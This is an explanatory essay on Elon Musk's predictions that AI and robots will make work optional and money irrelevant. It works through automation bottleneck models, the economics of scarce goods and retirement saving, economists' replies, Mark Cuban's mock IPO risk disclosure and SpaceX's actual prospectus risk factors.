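Tesla's robots could also be useful even if Brooks is right about their hands. Plenty of industrial work needs strength and endurance more than dexterity, and Tesla plans to start there. But making work optional requires machines that can do nearly all jobs. In January 2026, Musk predicted on Diamandis's podcast that Tesla's robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade, and surgery is among the hardest tests of dexterity.

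### Why the last tasks matter so much

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said in October that output would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain. A factory missing even one of them can't finish a robot. Economists apply the same reasoning to tasks, and it is probably the best argument against expecting a sudden jump to abundance.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and makes one product, which takes ten tasks. Each task needs the same amount of labour, and none can be left out. With ten workers on each task, the economy makes 100 units a year. Now machines take over five of the tasks at no cost. The 50 workers who did them move to the other five, so each remaining task has 20 workers and output doubles to 200. If machines take over nine tasks, all 100 workers do the last one, and output rises to 1,000.

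In general, when machines do a share *s* of the work for free, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating 50% of the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last tasks to be automated. In this example, automating the first half of the tasks adds 100 units a year, while going from 90% to 99% adds 9,000.

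The share of tasks robots are able to do can therefore matter much more than the number of robots. If robots could do only half of all tasks, a billion of them could at most double output, and another nine billion would add nothing, because the people doing the other half would soon be the limit. The Davos formula leaves this out, since it counts every robot as a worker who can go wherever work is needed. Musk recognized the point in the same conversation. "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all," he told Fink, because if only some people can do that work, the abundance can't be general.

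The model can also be applied to Musk's G20 figures. If AI alone adds 20 to 30% to the world economy, it has in effect taken over 17 to 23% of the work. A gain ten times larger, with robots, would make the economy three to four times its present size, which corresponds to machines doing 67 to 75% of the work. People would still do at least a quarter of today's tasks. In Riyadh in 2025, Musk imagined a world economy ten times its present size, which would require machines to do 90% of the work.

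In this economy the machines are free, so all the income goes to the workers, and the average wage doubles when output doubles. At 90% automation people earn ten times as much as before, because the machines' work is worthless until someone completes the one task in ten that remains. They could match their old income with a four-hour week. High wages would then bring about a version of Keynes's future, in which people could live well on very little work.

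Then machines learn to do the last task, and no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If a robot can do an hour of human work for a dollar, a person can earn roughly a dollar an hour at most, however rich the economy is. The wage falls from ten times its old level to the running cost of a robot. Labour, which had been the scarcest thing in the economy, becomes one of the cheapest, and people need another source of income just when the model predicts the greatest output.

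Wages may also fall long before that. In the example, everyone who lost a task found work on another one because output doubled, and output could double only because there were enough machines. Suppose instead that there are machines for five tasks, but only enough to make 120 units. The other five tasks then need 12 workers each, or 60 in all, which leaves 40 people out of work. They will compete for the 60 jobs by accepting less pay. A slow increase in robots might therefore be worse for wages than a fast one, if software eliminates office jobs in the meantime.

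The model's assumptions are stricter than reality in several ways. Real machines cost money, so their owners take part of the income. An accountant of 55 can't easily become a nurse, so the people who hold the remaining jobs may do very well while the others lose. People also don't consume goods and services in fixed proportions. If films become almost free and haircuts do not, people can watch more films and get fewer haircuts. The more willing they are to swap, the less the last human tasks limit growth, and the less bargaining power the people who do them have.

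How far such swaps can go depends on the task. More X-rays can't make up for a missing anaesthetist, for example. For housing, food, care and medicine, which make up most of living well, the strict version is probably more accurate.

### Marinescu's doubts about the date

Ioana Marinescu, who published a Brookings Institution working paper on the subject with her colleague Konrad Kording, told Rogelberg that she shares Musk's view of full-scale automation as the future of labour. She doubts his timeline of 10 or 20 years.

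She distinguishes AI, which is getting cheaper very quickly, from robots, which have stayed expensive and most of which do only specialised work. According to figures Rogelberg cites from Ramp, an expense-management software company, businesses paid $2.50 per million tokens in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. In the bottleneck model's terms, one group of tasks is close to free while the other still needs people. If computer work made up a third of all labour, automating all of it would raise output by half and no further.

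Marinescu also argues that mechanical engineering has decreasing returns. Engineers have been improving machines since the Industrial Revolution, so the easy improvements to motors and gears came long ago, and "it gets harder in order to make progress." AI is a younger technology, so its recent speed is a poor guide to how fast robot hardware will improve.

This applies better to the robot's hardware than to its software. General skill, which would set a humanoid apart from older machines, depends on software and data and could improve as fast as other AI has. Tesla has problems with both, as the AI still can't generalise and the gears and fingers still wear out. The record since Marinescu's interview in November 2025 fits her expectation fairly well, although Tesla's tenfold increase in weekly output shows that factories can still increase production quickly once they have a robot to build.

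Her third reason is that employers have been slower to adopt AI than many people expected. The same would probably be true of robots. A hospital has to buy and insure them, rearrange its wards and persuade patients to accept them, and faster chips don't speed up any of those steps.

### Robots that build robots

Musk answers doubts about speed by saying that robots will eventually manufacture other robots. He told the G20 meeting that this recursive effect would start slowly and then expand very fast. Some growth models support him.

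A farmer who buys a second tractor gains less from it than from the first, because one person can't drive both at once. For the same reason, countries can't grow quickly forever just by adding machines to a fixed number of workers. But if tractors drive themselves, the tenth is as useful as the first, as long as there is land for it to plough. When machines can replace people in every task, including making machines, population no longer limits growth. The speed of growth then depends on how soon a machine earns enough to pay for another.

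That could be very soon. A $20,000 robot that works 20 hours a day, doing work worth $10 an hour, would earn about $73,000 a year. In eight months, the doubling time Musk's forecast needs, it would earn more than twice the price of another robot. On these assumptions, robots could earn enough to fund the growth to a billion humanoids by 2036.

The assumptions are generous. The robot has to cost what Musk hopes, last longer than a few months and be hired out at $10 an hour while a billion others are also available. As the number of robots grows, the price of an hour's labour falls and each robot takes longer to pay for itself.

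The bottleneck argument also applies to building robots. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, including the work in mines and at gear suppliers, the same workforce can build at most ten times as many robots, unless workers move there from other industries. The explosive growth in the growth models comes from automating that last tenth. Models that assume 90% automation and models that assume complete automation can therefore give very different forecasts for nearly identical technology, and nobody yet knows which tasks will be automated last.

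Some limits would remain even if robots could do every human task. At Davos Musk put average electricity use in the United States at 500 gigawatts. A billion robots drawing 500 watts each around the clock would need another 500 gigawatts, not counting the data centres that train them or the factories that build them. Musk told the G20 meeting that AI chips alone would be at least 15 gigawatts short of power in 2027, because chip production was growing by 40 to 50% a year while the power available outside China was growing by only 10 to 20%. Robots could help to build solar farms and power lines, but the first robots have to be made using the grid, mines and gear factories that exist now, so the slow early part of Musk's curve will largely determine whether optional work could arrive in 10 years, in 20, or later.

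## December 2025 and January 2026: irrelevant money and needless saving

In December 2025, a month after Musk gave a date for work becoming optional, the investor Ray Dalio announced a donation to "Trump accounts", savings and investment accounts that Congress had created for American children. The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, had already donated. Musk called the Dells' donation "a nice gesture", but replied that there would be no poverty in the future and so no need to save, Fox Business reported.

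In January 2026 he gave adults similar advice. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPrize Foundation, asked him on a podcast who would have the money to buy what the machines produced, and whether governments would tax companies to provide it. Musk answered neither question and instead offered "one side recommendation", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He said people shouldn't "worry about squirreling money away for retirement" because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter.

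Musk qualified his advice against saving with "If any of the things that we've said are true", but that condition is far too weak. He had also said that AI could probably already do half or more of white-collar jobs, and if that alone were true, people would need more savings than before. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how a universal high income would operate, and guessed that it would come mainly through lower prices. He has since repeated the advice, calling saving for the distant future "pointless" in a post quoted in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026).

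Musk returned to the subject of money in a second conversation with Diamandis. He said that money would "stop being relevant at some point" and that AI would not use human currency, because it would care only about power and mass, "wattage and tonnage". The full podcast episode came out on 17 March 2026, but news reports usually date these remarks to June, when Diamandis posted a clip on the eve of the SpaceX share sale. In July Musk told The Economist that money would be irrelevant by 2036, as Lichtenberg reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026). "What do you want money for?" he asked, and answered that people want it for goods and services.

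### What money does

People use money mainly to pay for things, to compare the value of different things (as a unit of account), and to store value for later. Without it, a woman with a spare room who needs a dental crown would have to find a dentist who wants the room. Money lets her rent the room to anyone, compare the rent with the dentist's price, and save the rent to pay for the crown later.

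*Bad luck, six-figure earners* (Royle, 2025) quotes a podcast remark in which Musk described money more narrowly, as "a database for labor allocation". Wages guide people towards some jobs and away from others, and nobody would need them for that if machines did all the work. But prices also help to allocate land, electricity and the machines themselves. A robot building a clinic can't build a school at the same time, so whoever chooses between the two buildings needs some way to compare their costs and value.

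Wattage and tonnage don't remove that need. If AI systems traded energy with one another and measured the cost of every job in kilowatt-hours, the kilowatt-hour would be their unit of account. In January Musk similarly predicted that "the future currency will essentially just be wattage". In June he suggested that mass and energy could eventually replace dollars, according to Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026). That would be a new currency, and a hard one to save because storing electricity is expensive. Its users would probably trade promises of future electricity, which would also be money.

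His other argument is that output will grow faster than the supply of money, so prices will fall. But falling prices make each dollar more valuable and increase the real burden of debt. A family with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000 even if its wages had fallen along with prices, so money would matter a great deal to that family.

Musk is also building a payments business, X Money, inside his social network. It offers a deposit account, free transfers and a metal Visa card, according to Fortune (2026). This hardly conflicts with his forecast, which is about 2036.

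### Goods that are already almost free

The best evidence for Musk's prediction comes from things whose price has already collapsed. On the January podcast he talked about the time when "computer" was a job title and firms filled buildings with people who did calculations by hand. One laptop with a spreadsheet now does more than several hundred of them did. In 1927 a three-minute telephone call from New York to London cost $75, and today a video call between them costs nothing extra for anyone with an internet connection. Families once bought encyclopedias in instalments, and now hardly anyone pays to look up a fact.

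In these cases money has become irrelevant in everyday life. Nobody checks their bank balance before adding up a column of figures. The price doesn't have to reach zero. Tap water costs something in most rich countries, but few people think about the bill when they fill a glass. If food, medicine and housing went the same way, most people could go for weeks without thinking about money, even though it would still be in use. Musk's prediction would then be true in a loose sense, which is probably the one most of his listeners care about.

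Most of these examples are information, though, which costs almost nothing to copy. An online encyclopedia can serve another reader without using more paper, but every new house needs concrete and a plot of land. Musk expects robots to do for physical goods what computers did for arithmetic. Suppose a house in a popular city costs $500,000, of which $300,000 is for the land, and robots cut the cost of the building by 90%, from $200,000 to $20,000. The house now costs $320,000, but the robots haven't produced any more land. If buyers then use the money they have saved to outbid one another, and the plot rises to $480,000, the house costs $500,000 again.

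### What stays scarce

Whether buyers would bid up the land depends on what else they do with their money. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works this out in a theoretical model. People in the model buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that they can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. The total rent on the land is

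rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the unit cost of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy. The ratio β/γ measures how much people care about land compared with the general resource. The rent therefore depends on total spending on the automated good, qX, and a lower price doesn't always reduce total spending.

For example, suppose M is 100, β and γ are equal, and people spend 40 on automated goods, so the land earns 60. Now suppose the price of automated goods falls by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend only 20, and the rent on land rises to 80. If they buy ten times as many, they still spend 40 and the rent doesn't change. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend 60 and the rent falls to 40. Song reserves the word "abundance" for the case in which total spending on automated goods shrinks towards nothing. In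 that case, as machines satisfy people's other wants more completely, people can spend more of their money competing for land, and the rent rises towards its maximum.

The model uses no data and leaves out new construction and migration. If cheap transport or good remote work made many more places attractive, good locations would be less scarce than they are today. But the model does show that money can have value even when goods are very cheap.

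Energy might eventually become plentiful. Musk points out that the sun produces vastly more than people use, and he told Diamandis that the world would not run out. But AI would use much more of it, so energy could stay scarce as long as people and companies kept finding uses for more.

The rent that owners earn on computing hardware could fall or rise. In one version of Song's model, better technology gets so much more out of a fixed stock of hardware that the rent falls almost to zero. In another, the hardware's output has a hard limit while people still want more, and the rent rises by about a third.

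Technology can't remove the limit on human attention, because each person has only 24 hours in a day. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts higher pay for people who offer undivided human attention, and argues that some labour will survive because it is scarce, even where it is inefficient. But this depends on what people prefer. If most patients came to prefer robot nurses, human nurses could be scarce and still earn little.

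Some goods are valuable because other people lack them, so no increase in production can provide them to everyone. The investor Michael Saylor raised this objection to Musk in an interview, according to *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026). If everybody gets a house, Saylor said, "someone's going to want a house twice as big", and not everybody can have one in the Hamptons. Saylor's company has built its business around Bitcoin, an asset with a capped supply, so he has reason to like the idea that people will always pay for scarce things. Still, he is right that production has this limit. Musk expects AI and robots to "saturate all human desire", and they could satisfy everyone's desire for food, but they can't give everyone a bigger house than their neighbours.

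People could ration such things without money, but every method has drawbacks. Suppose 50,000 families want 1,000 houses on a beach. A lottery would be fair, but some winners would rather live in the mountains. A queue favours people with time to wait, and an official who chooses may choose friends. Song also considers giving everyone points that they can't sell. Points can spread access more evenly than inherited wealth does, but they prevent swaps that would please both sides. If people may trade their points, the points become money. Iain M. Banks describes a similar problem in his Culture novel *Look to Windward*, where people want concert tickets so badly that they trade favours for them, and one character remarks that they have reinvented money.

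None of this rules out optional work, because a person with a decent home, good food and good medical care can live well without bidding for a beach house. Work could become optional, as Musk predicts, if just the necessities became cheap enough for everyone, but money would become irrelevant only if nearly everything people want were plentiful. People might therefore be free not to work and still need some money, even if they needed much less.

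### The $500 question

Musk's advice on retirement has to work for people who don't know whether he is right. A woman who saves $500 a month for 30 years and earns 5% a year after inflation would pay in $180,000 and end up with about $416,000 in today's money. Withdrawing 4% of that a year would give her roughly $16,600 a year on top of any state pension. Just over half of the final sum would come from her payments in the first ten years, which have the longest time to grow and are the first she would skip if she followed Musk's advice.

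There are four possible outcomes.

| | Abundance reaches her | Abundance doesn't reach her |
|---|---|---|
| She saves | She spent less than she could have, and has a fund she hardly needs | She has about $416,000 |
| She doesn't save | She spent the money and lives well anyway | She has only a state pension, her family or a job to live on in old age |

Two of these outcomes are mistakes, and one is easier to recover from than the other. If she saves and abundance arrives after 20 years, she has paid in $120,000 but still has the fund, which has grown to about $206,000. She can stop saving and spend it on whatever still costs money. If she instead follows Musk's advice for 20 years and then sees that abundance isn't coming, she has to save about $2,680 a month for the last ten years to retire on time with $416,000. Many people couldn't do that, particularly if their pay had fallen in the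 meantime.

Needless saving has a cost too. A parent who goes without a holiday every year for 20 years doesn't get those years back. Whether to save therefore depends on the odds. If *p* is the chance that she will live well without savings, she should save when

(1 − *p*) × (the harm of having no savings when she needs them) > *p* × (the harm of having saved needlessly)

In the March conversation, Musk again put the chance of a great future at about 80%. At those odds, she should save if being caught without savings would be more than four times as bad as having saved needlessly. It could easily be that bad for someone who would otherwise have only a small state pension. Someone with a generous company pension might reasonably decide not to save. But 80% is too high for *p*, because Musk attached no deadline to it and she needs abundance to arrive by the time she retires. At even odds,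 she should save if being caught without savings would be even slightly worse than having saved needlessly.

The table also combines two very different futures in one column. In one, abundance doesn't reach her because the machines never arrive, but she can go on working. In the other, the machines arrive and make their owners rich, while her wages collapse and no government replaces the lost income. Savings would help her in both, but having none would be worse in the second than in an ordinary economy, because she couldn't fall back on a job. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who is about as optimistic as Musk about the technology, replied to the 2036 forecast that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

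Musk's forecast for the next few years is another reason to save. He told Diamandis that "the transition will be bumpy", with social unrest alongside prosperity, and that white-collar jobs would go first. An office worker could lose their job years before the predicted abundance arrives and need savings to pay the rent until then. Many people have little saved. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of American adults had an emergency fund worth three months' expenses, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings.

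Musk also said on the podcast that, for quality of life, it was "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". The reverse is probably true of retirement planning, though the advice may be good for a person's mood. Someone who didn't save because they wrongly expected AI to make savings unnecessary would have nothing to retire on, instead of the $416,000 they could have had.

### What economists and financial planners replied

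Most of the professionals who answered Musk made some version of the argument that saving needlessly is a smaller mistake than saving too little. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the New Zealand fund manager Simplicity, gave the simplest version in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). He said that if you save and things turn out better than expected, "yay", and if they don't, "you're still good". He added that no mechanism exists to make everyone equally well off. His reasoning is sound, except that it leaves out what people give up in order to save.

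Olivia Mitchell, a pensions specialist at the Wharton School, called Musk's advice risky and potentially financially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). A financial adviser writing for Fox News called it "reckless". Dean Anderson, who founded the investment firm Kernel Wealth, told RNZ that Musk was "accidentally proving exactly why we should save and invest", since his own fortune consists of assets and not wages. Musk describes his fortune similarly. When Diamandis teased him about becoming a multi-trillionaire just as money lost its value, he replied that he owned a percentage of the companies he had built. Advisers and fund managers earn fees when people save, and Musk has an interest in selling robots, but the argument about unequal errors doesn't depend on who makes it.

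The economist Allison Schrager gave the fullest reply, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. She is optimistic about AI and considered what would happen if it went well. If AI resembles railways or electricity, growth will be good but not extraordinary. American output per person grew by just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, a period that included several such inventions. Share prices would rise, but probably not by enough to rescue people who hadn't saved. If AI is a bigger change, it may cure diseases, and people will have more years of retirement to pay for. Musk also expects people to live longer, and told Diamandis that lifespans would increase significantly.

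Schrager also expects old people to keep wanting human company and care, which would become more expensive as other work was automated. Musk could answer that robots will provide that care for almost nothing. She doubts that even the best robot nurse could replace human contact, though nobody can settle that yet. She concedes that saving will have been unnecessary if AI kills everyone. Diamandis had made the same point on the podcast, where he interrupted Musk's advice with "Either we're not going to be here".

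### Interest rates and asset prices

The example assumed a 5% return, but a widespread belief in coming abundance would change the return. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In a common textbook model, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. In March Musk predicted an economy ten times its present size in ten years, which means growth of 26% a year. If everyone were certain of that and expected an equal share, the real interest rate would be around 27%, and anyone who ignored Musk's advice to stop saving would earn a very high return.

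Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, drops the assumption that income from AI is shared equally. In his model, AI takes over all human labour on some uncertain date, and the income from that labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth on that day. Households therefore save more to get a larger share, but because they all do so, none gets ahead, and they all consume less while they wait. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when AI income is shared equally.

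Musk's advice in effect assumes the equal version, in which everyone receives the same high income regardless of wealth and has no reason to compete. If income instead depends on wealth, the years before abundance are the most important time to save. Maresca probably exaggerates the competition, since he keeps the total amount of labour fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense. Musk expects billions of robots, which would provide more labour to share. The supply of land would not grow in the same way. In Song's model, each person's share of land is a weighted average of their share of spending power and their share of the scarce assets. With equal weights, someone with average spending power who owns none of the scarce assets gets half the average amount of land.

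Higher interest rates would badly hurt savers who hold long-term bonds. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only about $15 at 10%. The effect on shares is harder to predict, because higher rates reduce the present value of future profits, while abundance could make those profits much larger. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy after a sudden leap in AI, and the share going to the rest of the stock market shrinks. Households can buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages, and their demand pushes up the price. The insurance is incomplete because households can't buy the stakes that founders and private investors keep.

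Bond markets show little sign that investors expect abundance soon. Many estimates of the US natural interest rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail in a steady economy, have risen by only about one percentage point since 2020. Commentators often attribute part of the rise to AI, but the working paper *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* examines how markets moved when AI news came out and finds that such news doesn't explain it. A Reuters columnist, however, thinks long-term bonds may at last be adjusting to the scale of AI spending. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, writes that companies' heavy investment in data centres pushes rates up, but that weaker investment in housing has so far offset this. In a February 2026 poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the natural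 rate.

Investors can be wrong. Maresca took his dates from people who follow AI closely, and he notes that the average household probably expects the economy to carry on much as before. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of what will happen. Someone who trusts Musk's dates more than the bond market does should be wary of long-term bonds and want shares in the companies that will own the machines. Buying those shares is a form of saving, and Schrager has already done it through an index fund.

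## March 2026: Mark Cuban's mock risk disclosure and SpaceX's real one

In the spring of 2026, SpaceX was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. On Saturday 28 March, Musk posted on X: "Working will be optional in the future." He had given a date in his Washington forecast and odds in his Paris one, but this post included neither. Cuban replied that he couldn't wait to read the "Risks section" of Musk's IPO prospectus, then wrote a mock version in which Musk's company warned its own investors.

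News reports disagree about which company Cuban meant. Sri (2026), in *Will SpaceX IPO Prospectus Be Written By Grok?*, took it to be SpaceX, while GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says Work Will Be Optional* treated the post as a comment on X, the social network. SpaceX is much more likely. X had belonged to xAI since March 2025, and xAI to SpaceX since February 2026, so X would not have had its own IPO. Tesla had already gone public in 2010. Still, anyone who bought SpaceX shares would also be buying into X and its legal troubles, so the two readings overlap.

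None of these reports mentions a reply from Musk. His proposal for federal cheques came less than three weeks later.

### Why companies publish warnings about themselves

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is the prospectus. An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires the company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the discussion runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

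Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, says these warnings serve to inform investors and shield the company from lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If the company described a risk in advance, it has a good defense against an investor who claims not to have known about it.

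Warnings also help protect a company from lawsuits over its forecasts. SpaceX expects to start launching satellites that work as AI data centres as early as 2028. If by 2032 it has launched none, the share price has halved, and an investor sues over the 2028 date, SpaceX can point to its warning that nobody has ever operated such a data centre in orbit. Courts often hold that such a specific warning keeps a forecast from being misleading. In 1995 Congress gave companies a stronger defence for their forecasts, but it excluded IPOs, so a company selling shares for the first time has to rely on the older, less certain rule made by judges.

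A risk warning doesn't excuse a company for lying about present facts. A company can also get into legal trouble for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on that ground. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the shareholders alleged that it knew one firm already had. This is probably why SpaceX's lawyers so often write that a problem has occurred "in the past" and may occur again.

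Companies list many risks because adding a warning takes only a few lines and omitting one can lead to a lawsuit. SpaceX's list fills 38 pages, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* notes that such disclosures are routine and that some of the dangers may never materialise. Readers therefore can't tell how likely a risk is from its presence on the list. The amount of detail is a better guide, since lawyers tend to be specific about problems the company already has.

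Musk could predict on X that "working will be optional" without adding any warnings, because the claim is too vague for an investor to sue over. Cuban's joke put the prediction in a risk disclosure, where Musk's lawyers would have to write down what could go wrong.

### Cuban's six warnings

Cuban's mock disclosure begins with the company announcing that within four years it expects to "completely recreate all processes and procedures" in each organisation to replace people with humanoids and AI, as quoted in Yahoo! Finance's *Mark Cuban Says If Work Becomes Optional Like Elon Musk Predicts*. Four years from March 2026 is spring 2030, while Musk predicts that work will become optional between late 2035 and late 2045. If employers kept to Cuban's schedule and Musk's dates were right, people would lose their jobs between five and a half and fifteen and a half years before they could live well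 without one.

Such a plan is risky for the company too. An insurer that replaced its whole claims department at once, for example, would lose the people who remember why the old procedure made an exception for flooded basements. If the new system handled those claims badly, the insurer couldn't easily hire those people back.

His next warning, as Sri summarises it, was that the company's results could depend on securing the intellectual property needed to train systems such as Grok. AI models learn from what people have written, drawn and programmed, and the owners of that work can charge for it or refuse to license it. The supply may also shrink. If a local newspaper closes because its readers ask a chatbot for the news instead, the chatbot's owner loses a source of new facts about that town. A shrinking supply matters less for mathematics or programming, where models can be trained on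 problems whose answers a computer can check.

Cuban also wrote that if work became optional, governments at every level would introduce "new and unpredictable taxes", including a "robot utilization tax" and a "token utilization tax". These could "completely change the economics of our industry" and reduce what shareholders earn.

This is the most serious of the six warnings, because it follows from Musk's own prediction. GOBankingRates notes that individual income taxes provide about half of US federal revenue, and Social Security and Medicare taxes another 35%. Social Security and Medicare taxes fall almost entirely on wages, so if total wages halved, those taxes alone would bring in roughly $17 less for every $100 the federal government now collects. Income tax receipts would probably fall too, though people also pay income tax on dividends and investment gains, which might rise. At the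 same time, more people would need the government's help.

Musk's universal high income makes the problem harder for shareholders. If it comes as cheques, the owners of the machines would probably have to fund them, because they will have most of the money. If it comes as very low prices, companies have to pass their savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Shareholders could still do well, because if the economy grew tenfold and the share of income going to profits halved, profits would be five times what they are today. But an investor deciding what to pay for a share in 2026 can't know how large either change will be, so Cuban's word "unpredictable" is accurate.

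Cuban was at least partly serious about this one. He had brought up robot taxes three months earlier, when Musk was predicting double-digit economic growth, according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Says We Need To Talk About Robot Taxes* (2025).

The remaining warnings are sillier, though each has a point. Cuban suggested that Nasdaq, where the company planned to list, "may not be able to implement AI effectively", which could affect whether anyone could trade the shares. Exchanges do fail under strain. When Facebook went public in May 2012, a fault in Nasdaq's systems delayed the start of trading and left some investors waiting hours to learn whether their orders had gone through. The SEC later fined Nasdaq $10 million. AI programs that trade faster and in greater numbers than people would put more strain on an exchange. A company could be ready for AI long before its exchange was, or before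 the courts, tax offices and benefit agencies that would have to cope with optional work.

In Cuban's mock disclosure, the company would move its shares to a blockchain created by Grok if Nasdaq failed. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a tokenised share is an entry in it that represents a share. Some investors want something similar. Haider mentions the venture capitalist Tim Draper, who imagines companies raising capital, paying staff and settling taxes through Bitcoin. In Cuban's version, the company's own AI would build the record of who owns the company, which is a conflict of interest. Shareholders would also still need courts, even with a better ledger, because a record that Alice owns 100 shares can't make the directors treat her fairly.

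The mock prospectus ended with a statement that Grok had generated "87 percent of the words" in it. Haider reports this as something Cuban revealed about the parody, while GOBankingRates treats it as satire. Satire seems more likely, because the line is part of the invented prospectus.

Lawyers who left 87% of the work to Grok would still have to check what it wrote, so they couldn't produce the 7.7 times as many prospectuses that the bottleneck model's formula gives. The company is legally liable for a false statement no matter who drafted it, and its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves only by showing that they took reasonable care. Grok can't be sued, so the need for someone to take responsibility may keep some people in work even after a machine can write the document, though far fewer than write it now.

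Cuban closed in his own voice, predicting that SEC disclosures and contractual protections would become "insane". "Our legal system is yesterday," he wrote.

### SpaceX's prospectus

Wang reported the first excerpts from SpaceX's real risk factors on 21 April, before the filing was public. They showed the contrast that Cuban had joked about. Musk had called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" at Davos in January, but SpaceX warned in the filing that they "may not achieve commercial viability". The company published the registration statement on 20 May and amended it on 1 June.

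The summary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a good deal like what Musk says on podcasts. SpaceX twice promises an "age of abundance". It estimates that its potential markets, excluding China and Russia, are worth $28.5 trillion, of which business applications of AI make up $22.7 trillion, or about 80%. Companies spend far less than that on software today. Some of the money could come from growth, but much of it would presumably have to come from what companies now spend on other things, and wages are the largest expense for many of them. SpaceX doesn't conclude that the money would come from wages, though it does warn that its market estimates may be wrong.

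The table compares Cuban's warnings with the amended filing's summary and risk factors.

| Cuban's warning | What SpaceX wrote |
|---|---|
| Humanoids and AI replace people within four years | A plan for software that could transform how companies work, but no risk factor on humanoids or job losses |
| Grok depends on training material | Detailed warnings about copyright suits, licences and data from X |
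| New robot and token taxes | A general warning about changes in tax law |
| Nasdaq can't handle AI | Nothing, although SpaceX applied to list on Nasdaq |
| Shares move to a Grok blockchain | Nothing on tokenised shares; cryptocurrency comes up only as a possible legal issue for X's payments product |
| Grok wrote 87% of the prospectus | Nothing about Grok as author, but a warning that its output may be false |

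SpaceX's real disclosure presents something close to Cuban's first item as a selling point. SpaceX and Tesla are developing a system called Macrohard, a play on Microsoft, which is meant to imitate the work people do on computers and eventually to create a "fully AI-operated software company". SpaceX believes Macrohard could "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate". This is close to Cuban's line about recreating all processes and procedures, but without his four-year deadline. SpaceX describes the result as higher human productivity and doesn't mention replacing anyone.

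Only one sentence in SpaceX's risk factors, on page 48, comes close to Cuban's subject. SpaceX warns that if people see AI as "significantly disruptive to society", the result could be government restrictions or bans, "societal concerns or unrest, or both", any of which could hurt its AI business. The sentence is near the end of a long paragraph about faulty or harmful AI output, and it is not in the two-page summary of risks. The warning fits Musk's own forecast, since he had told Diamandis to expect social unrest during the transition.

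The danger in that sentence is that people will object to the disruption. Job losses matter to the warning only if they lead to a new law or a riot. In its risk factors, a company has to explain what could harm its shareholders, not what its products could do to everyone else, so a prospectus is unlikely to cover the social costs of optional work.

Even on those terms, SpaceX left out what seems an important risk, that AI could reduce its own customers' income. Its internet and phone business, mainly Starlink, brought in 61% of its revenue in 2025, and the average Starlink subscriber paid $66 a month in early 2026. A household that has lost its wages may well cancel. SpaceX warns in general terms that a downturn or lower consumer spending would reduce demand, but it doesn't consider that AI could be the cause. The Triple Revolution committee worried in 1964 that automation would reduce demand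 in this way.

The training-data warnings are far more specific. SpaceX faces a lawsuit alleging that it used copyrighted works to train its models, and it says it may have to buy licences on unfavourable terms. It also depends on X for training data. People and programs publish about 350 million posts a day there, and if users leave or post less of value, Grok has less to learn from. SpaceX notes in its glossary that the daily figure may include posts written by AI. If that share grows, Grok will increasingly learn from the output of other models, and perhaps from its own.

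On taxes, SpaceX says only that changes in the law could create "new or additional tax liabilities". That wording would cover a robot tax or a token tax, which gives the company some legal cover, but investors can't tell from it how much a token tax would matter. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX argues that the company able to produce tokens most cheaply has a lasting advantage, and it expects to become that company by putting data centres in space. A tax on each token would raise the cost SpaceX is spending billions to lower, though its rivals would have to pay the tax too.

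The omission has reasonable explanations. No such federal tax existed, and a prospectus that listed every tax a politician might propose would be useless. SpaceX did warn about asteroid mining and passenger flights to Mars, so distance in time can't be the reason. But those ventures are part of its business plan, while optional work is one of Musk's public predictions, which SpaceX didn't ask investors to rely on.

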